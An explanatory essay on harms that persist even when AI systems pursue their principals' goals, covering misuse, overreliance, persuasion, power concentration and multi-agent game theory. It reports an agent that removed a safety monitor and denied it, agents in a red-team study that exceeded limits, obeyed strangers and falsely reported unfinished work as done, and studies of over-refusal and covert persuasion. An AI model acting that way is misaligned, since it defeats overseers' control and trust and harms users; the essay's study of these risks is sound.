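# Risks that remain when AI systems' goals are aligned: users, other agents and society

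## What does it mean to align an AI system's goals, and what does that leave open?

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. The worry is that a capable system may come out of training with a different goal and act on it. Solving this problem would remove a large source of danger, but an aligned system can still contribute to harm. Its owner may use it to defraud someone, or it may act on wrong information. Thousands of aligned systems, each doing what its owner asked, may also together cause an outcome that no owner asked for.

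The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal, using tools or other access to the world, such as a browser or somebody's email account. *Goal alignment* means that the system pursues what its principal intends. It comes in degrees, for which theorists have proposed formal measures. The *deployment context* is the people, tools, permissions, other systems and institutions that the system works among. Goal alignment is a relation between a system and its principal, so a person can know that a system is aligned without knowing anything about its deployment context. A model that is harmless when it only drafts letters can be dangerous when it can also send payments, even if its goals are the same.

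### Aligned with whom?

People who call a system aligned may mean that it does what its user intends, behaves as its developer specified, or serves the good of everyone its actions affect. Even in small matters, a system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

An AI agent can do exactly what its user wants and still harm other people. Suppose a woman asks an agent to secure a table for six on Saturday night. The agent books a table at each of four restaurants, waits while her friends argue over where to go, and cancels three of the bookings an hour before dinner. Those three restaurants now have an empty table on their best night of the week, and the parties who had asked for those tables have gone elsewhere. If alignment means serving the user's intent, it doesn't cover this harm, or the harm done by a scalper who has the agent book every good table in town and then resells the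 bookings.

If the developer has specified that the agent should keep side effects small and tell the user about them, it books one table and asks before taking a second. This reduces the remaining risk, but only where the developer's rules apply and the user doesn't overrule them. An agent that served the good of everyone affected would refuse to hold four tables whatever its user said. This would protect the restaurants best, but the woman would have an agent that doesn't always do as she asks. Somebody would also have to decide how much a restaurateur's Saturday business counts against her convenience. If the developer decides this badly, every copy of the agent will make the same mistake.

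Even the considerate agent doesn't know what other agents are doing. A few thousand of them, each looking for the place where one more booking would do the least harm, could pick the same place in the same minute. This isn't misalignment in the narrow sense, which takes the principal's intent as the target. The narrow sense is more useful than a broad one that also counts bad outcomes for the people affected as misalignment. The broad sense makes "aligned systems do no harm" true by definition, which doesn't help anyone build a system or decide where to use it. The principal is often the user, but not always. When a shop puts an agent on its website, the principal is the shop, not the customer who types to the agent.

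### What developers now aim for

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that companies around the world now publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave. Among the most detailed is the Model Spec from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

The core of OpenAI's Model Spec is a chain of command. It gives every rule and instruction a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. The highest level consists of hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override. OpenAI keeps these mostly for catastrophic risk, direct physical harm, law-breaking and attempts to undermine the chain itself. Lower levels include defaults, which people can change. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is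 the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments at a very broad level. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and a reply that dwells on the ethics of tobacco counts as a violation. Writing the plan fits both the user's intent and the developer's specification, but it arguably goes against the overall good of everyone affected, including future smokers.

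On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation, but it no longer means following instructions to the letter. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and to understand people's intentions and values.

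A model can also go too far in inferring what a person wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants, because the latter "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI's example is an angry email that its writer might later regret. The model may point this out, but it may not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the writer has already made.

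Two of the values concern people other than the user. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. So OpenAI's target is a developer's specification that consists largely of serving the user's intent, with some weight given to other people and a few fixed limits.

Much of this may not be new. Mowshowitz finds the revised Spec close to the old one in philosophy and in practice, with the red lines unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already had those lines, including a commitment that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate acts of violence and other severe harms. OpenAI also loosened one rule. Users can now override the requirement to control side effects, which nobody could override before, although Mowshowitz passes on the view that this makes no practical difference.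 The woman who explicitly tells her agent to hold all four tables now seems to have a fair chance of getting them.

OpenAI also rewrote the Spec's list of sources of risk, which now has three entries: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Each entry identifies someone or something at fault, so the list omits cases where nothing is, such as thousands of considerate agents converging on one restaurant. OpenAI does say that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, let alone the world the product enters.

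### Accidents, misuse and structure

Even before the Spec, writers on AI policy sorted the dangers by what or who was to blame. They called it an accident when a system behaved in unintended ways, and misuse when a person used it unethically. A self-driving car misreading the road is an accident, and forging a video to disrupt an election is misuse.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that classifying risks as misuse or accidents directs attention to the last step in the chain of causes. Thinking in terms of misuse leads people to focus on stopping a malicious individual, and thinking in terms of accidents leads them to focus on making an engineer more careful. On either view, one actor could have greatly reduced the chance of harm by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed instead that in many situations a change in one actor's behaviour would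 barely change the level of risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody had to misuse them, so if the reading is right, the harm fits under neither heading.

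The structural perspective covers how AI changes people's circumstances, for instance whether it makes a defensive move look like an attack or puts private gain at odds with public safety. It also covers how those circumstances shape AI, through the commercial or military pressures on the people who build and use it.

### Four kinds of risk and a test

Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and was one of the authors when Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, replaced the pair of headings with four. (AGI is artificial general intelligence; the authors have in mind a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

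In this scheme, *misuse* is a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. *Misalignment* is a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, as when it confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. "Knowingly" has a broad sense here, which includes a learned bias and even a system that training has led to believe some harmful act is good. A *mistake* is harm the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads and burns out a line that it did not know needed maintenance. *Structural risks* are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems.

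The paper separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks because they need different remedies, and it goes on to address only the first two. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes involve no adversary and happen because the world is complicated, and ordinary safety engineering helps a good deal. Structural risks come from incentives and culture, and often call for new norms or institutions. The categories overlap, as the paper points out. For example, a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out a copy of it would fall under both misuse and misalignment. The categories also do not cover every risk.

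They measure alignment against the developer's intent throughout. Measured against the user's intent, the system that loyally helps the hacker would be perfectly aligned. Assuming that a system's goals are aligned therefore rules out misalignment, but not mistakes or structural risks. How much it reduces misuse depends on whose intent the system follows. A system aligned with the developer will at least refuse the attacks it recognises, whereas one aligned with the hacker will help carry them out.

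Shah and colleagues give a test for the fourth heading, structural harms. A harm is not structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have been enough to prevent it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit. By DeepMind's test, this harm was not structural, because turning one safety control back on would have prevented it.

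One risk that passes the test arises when two nuclear powers each have AI that can track the other's hidden missiles and submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the mechanism, which remains hypothetical. Deterrence depends on each side being sure that it could strike back after an attack. Once both doubt it, both have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if each wants only to defend itself. Realigning one tracking system would not help, since it already does what its government wants. Limiting one system would still leave its owner exposed to the other. A calm leader can hold back, but the other side can still start the war.

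Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash to show how structure matters, but DeepMind's test excludes it. Shah and colleagues ask whether a given harm would have happened, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask about the level of risk. A working brake in one car would not have changed the pressure on the engineers, and another dangerous shortcut would still have followed. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, extends the second view by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, so that it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. A commenter objected to calling the crash an accident, arguing that the engineers almost certainly realised the car would be less safe. The post's author partly agreed, and added that things go wrong through malice, incompetence and incentives, often together.

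That seems right as advice to an investigator. DeepMind's stricter sense is more useful for working out who could prevent which harms, so from here on *structural risk* means harm from interaction among people, organisations or AI systems that changing any one of them would not have prevented. This definition excludes some harms with plainly structural causes, including the Uber crash.

### One or many

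A structural risk needs more than one party. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) proposed a notation for counting the parties, with humans always named before machines. Single/single delegation is one principal and one system, like the woman and her booking agent. If she has one agent for her diary and another for restaurants, that is single/multi. If all six friends share an agent, it is multi/single, and the agent has to handle their disagreements. Saturday night across the whole town, with many diners and many agents, is multi/multi. A company or a ministry can count as a single principal if it is united enough for a system to treat it as one person, though Critch and Krueger leave open when that is so.

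They observed that most technical work on AI safety had dealt with the single/single case, and they expected that case not to last. The number of principals is likely to grow because outsiders will want a share in the control of any powerful system, and its makers may disagree about how to use it once they see what it can do. The number of systems is likely to grow too, since the makers have strong reasons to sell copies and their rivals have strong reasons to build an equivalent.

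People disagree about whether this calls for preparation. An optimist can point out that people have coordinated on technology before. In 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned them. A pessimist can cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms sent the American stock market into a sudden plunge. Critch and Krueger recommend preparing, without saying who will turn out to be right. The two examples are not evenly matched, because negotiators had years to respond to the ozone damage and traders had only minutes to respond to the crash.

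*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but fail to act together, as when the woman's agent and her husband's each book a table for the same dinner. In *conflict*, agents with different goals harm each other or waste what they could have shared, as when two diners' agents each hoard bookings to keep them from the other diner. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when others need them to compete or stay independent. Markets are the standard case, and the agents that set prices for the town's restaurants might learn to keep all the prices high.

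Goal alignment does not rule out miscoordination, conflict or collusion. The couple's agents share a goal but lack knowledge of each other. In the hoarding case, each agent's loyalty is part of the problem. Hammond and colleagues note that aligning agents with different actors will not prevent conflict if the actors' own interests diverge. Collusion may benefit the restaurant owners at their customers' expense. They add that errors which are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network, and that a group may acquire dangerous abilities or goals that no member has.

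### The supposition

Suppose every AI system pursues what its principal intends. This assumption covers only the systems' goals. A system may still lack knowledge or carry out its task badly, and its principal may intend to defraud people.

The Model Spec is a target, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect it, for several reasons. Training lags behind the text and sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts it. No training can cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones in new situations. Anthropic also publishes a target for its Claude models, and warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The gap can be wide. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the new Spec came out, OpenAI reported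 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

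## How can people come to harm through a system that does what its user wants?

An aligned system can contribute to harm even without interacting with other AI systems. Its user may want to cause harm. People may trust the system so much that nobody catches its mistakes, or it may be working for someone other than the person it talks to. It may also be used in a role where doing its job well causes damage. Some of these harms depend on a flaw in the system, which engineers can hope to fix. Others would remain even if the system worked perfectly, and addressing them requires a broader alignment target or measures outside the system.

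### Users who mean harm

A poorly aligned assistant misreads a fraudster's instructions, drifts off the task and needs watching, just as it does for any other user. If its developer makes it better at working out what users want, the fraudster benefits too. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that a narrow focus on making agents reliable for a single user "might embolden malicious actors".

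Kolt, a legal scholar, compares AI agents with human ones such as brokers and company directors. The common law expects human agents to interpret vague instructions according to what the person they act for reasonably wants, but it requires them to obey only lawful instructions. Human accomplices also have reasons to hold back, because they risk prison or a damaged reputation. Kolt points out that such penalties don't obviously deter an AI agent, which by default values neither money nor freedom. A criminal who replaces an accomplice with an obedient AI agent therefore no longer faces the risk that the accomplice will refuse to help.

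An agent can harm people even when its user isn't a criminal. In one of Kolt's examples, an agent running an online business overcharges some customers unfairly, or buys products that do great environmental damage. He concludes that agents should serve a broader set of interests than their users', but leaves open whose interests those are and how an agent should weigh them.

### What refusals change

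Developers train models to refuse certain requests so that the models don't simply do whatever the user wants. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested this with requests that a would-be dictator might make, such as building a mass surveillance system or using customer data to find a company's critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 half, and DeepSeek V3.2 only about a fifth. But all five models did almost all of the routine programming jobs Hall gave them on code that plainly served an authoritarian project. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

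This is partly a flaw in the model, because a more attentive one would have noticed what the code was for. But users who know which details would reveal their purpose can leave them out. A model that sees only one innocent-looking piece of a harmful project has no grounds for refusing, however good its values are.

A malicious user can also choose which model to ask. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for things like joining extremist groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Models differ less sharply on milder requests. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, sent 24 models 576 requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's, plus a control set in which nobody's power changed.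 The most reluctant model refused about 35 per cent of all requests, including the controls, and the least reluctant refused about 1 per cent.

On average, the models in PowerBench refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user gained power at nobody's expense, and 23.6 per cent of those in which the user took it from somebody else. Refusals of these power grabs rose from 13.8 per cent when the loser was one person to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society, so the models still helped with more than half of the largest grabs. Helping was not necessarily wrong, since the requests mentioned no harmful or illegal means, and people can take power from each other legitimately, as when they win an election or a promotion. The experiment recorded only a model's first answer, so it can't show what a persistent user would get.

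Refusing more requests can also harm people. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing use. A model usually can't tell why someone wants an email, so a safeguard that stops it writing fraudulent ones will probably stop some honest ones too. Refusals can also harm the people whom a ban on helping dictators should protect. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, report that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help users get round rules, even when the rules are absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, ten commercial models refused 34 per cent of requests for material criticising governments in restrictive countries, compared with 14 per cent in permissive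 ones.

Refusals therefore make misuse harder without ending it. They stop people who ask openly and don't try again elsewhere, and these people may be a large share of those who would do harm on impulse. Refusals do much less to stop someone who is patient.

### Seizing power with obedient systems

The most dangerous user may be someone with privileged access to the system. In the past, anyone who wanted to overthrow a government needed help from many people, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own systems before releasing them, describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next system. Without oversight, they begin to use it to gather power for themselves, and the system does the work that once required many conspirators.

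This scenario can happen without misalignment. It gets worse as the system becomes more obedient, because obedience removes the chance that a subordinate will refuse. Tests of public models can't rule it out. Hall notes that if the head of an AI company can change the model at will, nobody will discover this by questioning the public version.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research on coups to caution that AI systems can contribute to a coup but can't bring one about merely by coordinating. Whether soldiers comply depends partly on visible signs of who is in control and on whom they expect others to support. As long as people hold the weapons, plotters have to win them over or convince them that the outcome is settled. This protection weakens if machines take over more of the soldiers' and officials' work, but a ruler who makes that change comes to depend on the AI agents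 and the companies that provide them.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* also points out that democracies now decay more often through leaders in office extending their own powers than through coups. This is harder for a model to recognise than a coup. Hall gives the example of an official who asks for help to "optimize citizen engagement scoring", which could be ordinary administration or the start of a system of repression.

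A model that put the constitution above its user's wishes would be a less useful tool for either kind of takeover. Developers have moved some way towards this. Martorell and colleagues cite Anthropic's published position that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately. But whoever controls training decides what the model is trained to value, and a small group inside the company could remove the rule from its own copy. The rule therefore protects the public only if nobody can change it in secret. Hall also sets out an objection of principle, without fully endorsing it. Voters and courts already decide what officials may do, and a private company whose models overrule an elected government would be taking over that role. Hall would have models recognise what they are helping to build, and leave laws and contracts to settle what should follow. That seems reasonable for a government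 under the rule of law, but it offers little protection against one that no longer obeys the law.

### Relying on the system too much

A user with good intentions can do harm by believing a system that is wrong. Hoffmann studied cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 cases in which AI did harm or nearly did. In one, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before the company invalidated a result, and they should have realised from such a high rate that something was wrong with the software. But they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and classed all the others as questionable. The British government cancelled thousands of visas and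 began deporting people.

Hoffmann attributes this partly to *automation bias*, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is. Another likely cause is anchoring, in which people stay close to the first answer they see. The case also depended on a flaw in the software, since reviewers would have had few errors to miss if it had been accurate.

Better software reduces this kind of harm less than one might expect, though, because people adjust to it. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in every thousand decisions and its supervisor misses two of them. An improved version makes only one mistake in a thousand, but the supervisor has stopped checking by then and misses it. The system has become ten times as reliable, but the number of mistakes that get through has only halved. Something similar happens with partly self-driving cars. The American road safety regulator uses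 the term "automation complacency" for drivers who trust the car too much and stop paying attention. The regulator also faulted the design. In many crashes, the car handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

In other cases the supervisor knows better but follows the machine anyway. NarxCare, a tool that American doctors and pharmacists use, gives each patient a score for the risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should inform doctors' decisions, not replace their judgement. But many states require doctors to check the tool before they prescribe certain drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the scores closely, and some patients in severe pain go without medicine they need. This could happen even if every score were correct, because a patient with a high risk of misuse may also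 be in great pain. A wider alignment target would do little here, because the pressure comes from the law and the police.

Warning people about the problem has had mixed results. Hoffmann reports that people who know little about AI rely on it more, while people who know a lot tend to distrust it too much, which also made their decisions less accurate. Designers often add explanations of the system's reasoning to help people judge it, but these explanations have sometimes made the biases worse.

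A more recent study suggests that people can check little for themselves during a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions in writing with an AI system or a human, then fact-checked what the persuaders had written. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. These results show that people's judgement was weak at one moment, but not that using AI had weakened it.

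People can gradually lose skills by relying on an AI system, even if the system has no flaws. A student whose assistant writes all of her essays gets no practice at writing, and the better the essays are, the less reason she has to start writing her own. This kind of loss seldom appears in incident records, and Hoffmann leaves it out for that reason, along with other harms that don't happen on a particular day.

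An assistant designed to support a student's education as well as fulfill her requests could make her write a draft first. But if she asked for a finished essay, the assistant would be acting on its own view of what she really wants, which OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to do. A school can avoid this conflict by providing the assistant itself. The assistant then answers to the school, which can decide that it should teach rather than write essays for students.

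### Persuasion on somebody else's behalf

The person typing to an AI agent is often not its principal, as when a customer talks to a shop's agent. The law forbids a human agent to profit secretly from a principal's business or to help the other side. Kolt observes that AI agents, most of which come from for-profit companies, don't by default show this single-minded loyalty to their users. Users may not know about the conflict of interest. How much harm this can do depends partly on how persuasive the system is.

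In open argument, AI systems now change people's opinions more than skilled humans do. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the early experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a conversation of about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 8.2 points more than members of the public.

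The AI system's advantage seems to come from the quantity of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while a human debater wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were true.

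The researchers also tested this with real money, giving each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Much of the influence wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI's effect was still detectable, but the human persuaders' was not. Some months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

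All of these people had agreed to have the conversation, but an operator who wants to influence users without their noticing has a harder task. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general chatbot and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for their everyday questions. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into two groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other group had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some users in this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same policy.

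Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ. One open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, while the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

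The covert chatbot had few chances to raise the subject and did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four users in ten never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for roughly the last three weeks to create more chances. This rarity only partly explains the small effect. Among users who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained case. The method was also not entirely hidden, since users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it, although they used it just as much.

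Velez and colleagues chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views, so they would expect an even smaller effect on views about abortion or in a presidential election. But the effect could also be larger, because their instructions to the model were deliberately restrained and a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Even an effect of the size they found might decide a close election if it reached millions of voters.

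The experiment is less informative about sales agents. A general assistant has to wait for its user to mention the economy, but customers come to a sales agent to talk about what it sells, so it can try to persuade them in every conversation. The persuasion also only has to last until the customer has paid, not for ten months. The strong results for open persuasion therefore seem a better guide to commercial agents than the weak results for covert persuasion, although neither experiment tested selling.

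The covert chatbot was following its operator's instructions, so none of this depends on a flaw in the system. A developer could forbid hidden agendas and false claims even when the operator wants them, which would remove much of the harm. Outsiders could also check for covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. It would be harder to object to a system that openly and truthfully asks people to support a charity. But any campaign with enough money can buy the same ability, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying these systems could decide which causes they will argue for. Widening the alignment target beyond the user's wishes would give developers more of that power.

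### Systems that don't fit where people put them

Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by how the harm came about. Failures of the AI system itself played a part in 89 of them. Other incidents involved misuse, attacks on the system, systems built to do harm, or human supervisors who failed to step in. Hoffmann calls the remaining mechanism *integration harm*, in which the system works as intended and nobody abuses it, but it does damage in the setting where it is used. The sample is weak evidence of how common this is, because the database relies on news reports and journalists prefer more dramatic stories.

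Starbucks, for example, used an algorithm to match its staff's shifts to the number of customers it expected. The schedules changed constantly and often came at short notice, so workers couldn't plan their lives or count on a steady income. The algorithm served the company's interest in saving money. The company could have helped its workers by also making predictable hours one of the algorithm's goals.

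A wider target is harder to define for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. The Chicago police began using it in 2016, and over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers checking possible gunshots weren't available for other emergencies, so police took longer to reach people who had called for help and were less likely to make an arrest. The police department, unlike a network of microphones, could have weighed one emergency against another by deciding how many officers to send.

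When agents can act on their own, the problem of fit extends to people's private affairs. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test of six agents that had email accounts and long-term memory and could run commands on their own computers and rewrite their own instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some in good faith and others trying to break them.

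The researchers found at least ten serious security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away private information and believed people who pretended to be somebody else. Some took destructive actions on their own computers or used resources without limit, and unsafe habits spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their results show what can go wrong but not how likely it is.

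The makers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, advise against letting several people use one agent, and especially against letting strangers message it directly. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge ignoring this advice, and they gave the agents more freedom than the default settings allow. An agent on a private computer with one user should do what it is told, but this obedience becomes a weakness when strangers can write to it too. Keeping strangers out would have prevented some of the failures, but others, such as reporting unfinished work as finished, are flaws wherever the agent runs.

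Caring about more people would not have fixed the confusion over whom to obey, and might have made it worse. In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking her twice whether she was sure, it reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail. By going to such lengths for a stranger, it harmed its owner.

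## Why can agents that each serve their principal well leave everyone worse off?

When two people each send an agent to act for them, what one agent can achieve depends on what the other does. Even if both agents are loyal and make no mistakes, their principals may end up with less than they could have had. Game theorists have long studied this problem among people and firms. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) adapts methods from game theory to AI. It uses *delegation games*, formal models in which several principals each send an agent to act for them in a shared situation. These models separate losses caused by disloyal or incompetent agents from losses that loyal, competent agents cause together.

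### Two cars and two roads

Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars, each with one passenger, that can take either the autobahn (A) or a beachfront road (B). A car's payoff is 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront, in units that combine speed and comfort. If both cars choose the same road, they hold each other up, which lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose for now that each passenger wants exactly what their car is trying to achieve, so both cars are perfectly aligned. Each cell below shows the first car's payoff, then the second car's.

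| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the second car takes the autobahn, the first car gets 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. If the second car takes the beachfront, the first gets 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. The autobahn is therefore the first car's best choice whatever the second does, and the same reasoning applies to the second car. Both take the autobahn and get 3 each. If they split up instead, one would get 6 and the other 2, so by taking turns on the autobahn over many journeys, each could average 4. Both passengers would prefer that to the 3 they get when each car does what is best for its own passenger.

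Two cars on the autobahn are in a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The *price of anarchy* compares the players' best possible average welfare with their average welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, usually as a ratio. Here the ratio is 4 to 3, or about 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that self-interest does not reduce the group's welfare.

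This small example isn't a structural risk in the strict sense, because either car could end the congestion by itself. But the car that moved to the beachfront would get 2 instead of 3, and so would serve its own passenger worse. With a thousand cars on the autobahn, moving one car would hardly shorten the queue.

In the original example, the passengers' tastes differ from their cars', and better alignment helps. The first passenger gets 4 from the beachfront if the other car stays away, and 2 from a crowded autobahn. The second passenger's tastes are close to the second car's. The misaligned cars both take the autobahn, which gives the passengers 2 and 3, an average of 2.5. If each car adopted its own passenger's preferences, the beachfront would be at least as good as the autobahn for the first car, whatever the other car did, and the autobahn would be at least as good as the beachfront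 for the second. They would split up, and the passengers would get 4 and 6, an average of 5. So alignment can remove a conflict that only the agents had, but not one between passengers who both want an empty autobahn.

### Measuring loyalty, skill and cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

*Individual alignment* (IA) compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. A car that rates two roads at 60 and 20 makes the same choices as one that rates them at 6 and 2, so the measure first converts both sets of payoffs to a standard scale. IA is then 1 − d/2, where d is the distance between the converted payoffs. It is 1 when the preferences are identical and 0 when they are exactly opposite. In the version where the passengers' tastes differ from their cars', a simple distance measure gives the first car an alignment of 1/3 and the second 5/6.

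*Individual capability* (IC) measures how well an agent responds to what the others are doing. If an agent earns 4.5 when its best response would earn 6 and its worst 0, its IC is 0.75. In general, IC = 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the range between the worst and best payoffs that the agent misses.

*Collective alignment* (CA) measures how close the agents' preferences are to the welfare of the whole group, with more weight on agents that have more at stake. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. The two cars have a CA of 1/3 under the simple measure of distance. They agree that meeting on the beachfront would be the worst outcome, but each wants the autobahn to itself.

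*Collective capability* (CC) is the share of the loss from self-interest that the agents avoid. Competent cars that always meet on the autobahn average 3 and score 0. If they split up on every journey, they average 4 and score 1, and if they split up on half, they average 3.5 and score 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on how the agents avoid the loss, whether through a promise, a signal or a rule of the road.

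### What loyal and competent agents can still lose

Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and individually capable agents can lose almost everything. Call the best average welfare that the principals could reach W, and the average they get in equilibrium E. Let R be the range from the average if everybody got their worst outcome to the average if everybody got their favourite, even where no single outcome could give them all that. Lemma 2 in their paper is that for any x above 0, however small, there is a game with two players and two choices in which IA = 1 and IC = 1 for both agents, only one Nash equilibrium exists, and

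(W − E) / R = 1 − x.

The proof uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can each cooperate or betray the other. With x = 0.02, each player gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 1 and the partner gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 0.01 more by betraying. Two loyal and competent agents will therefore both betray, and each principal will get 0.98 less, on a scale from 0 to 1, than if both had cooperated.

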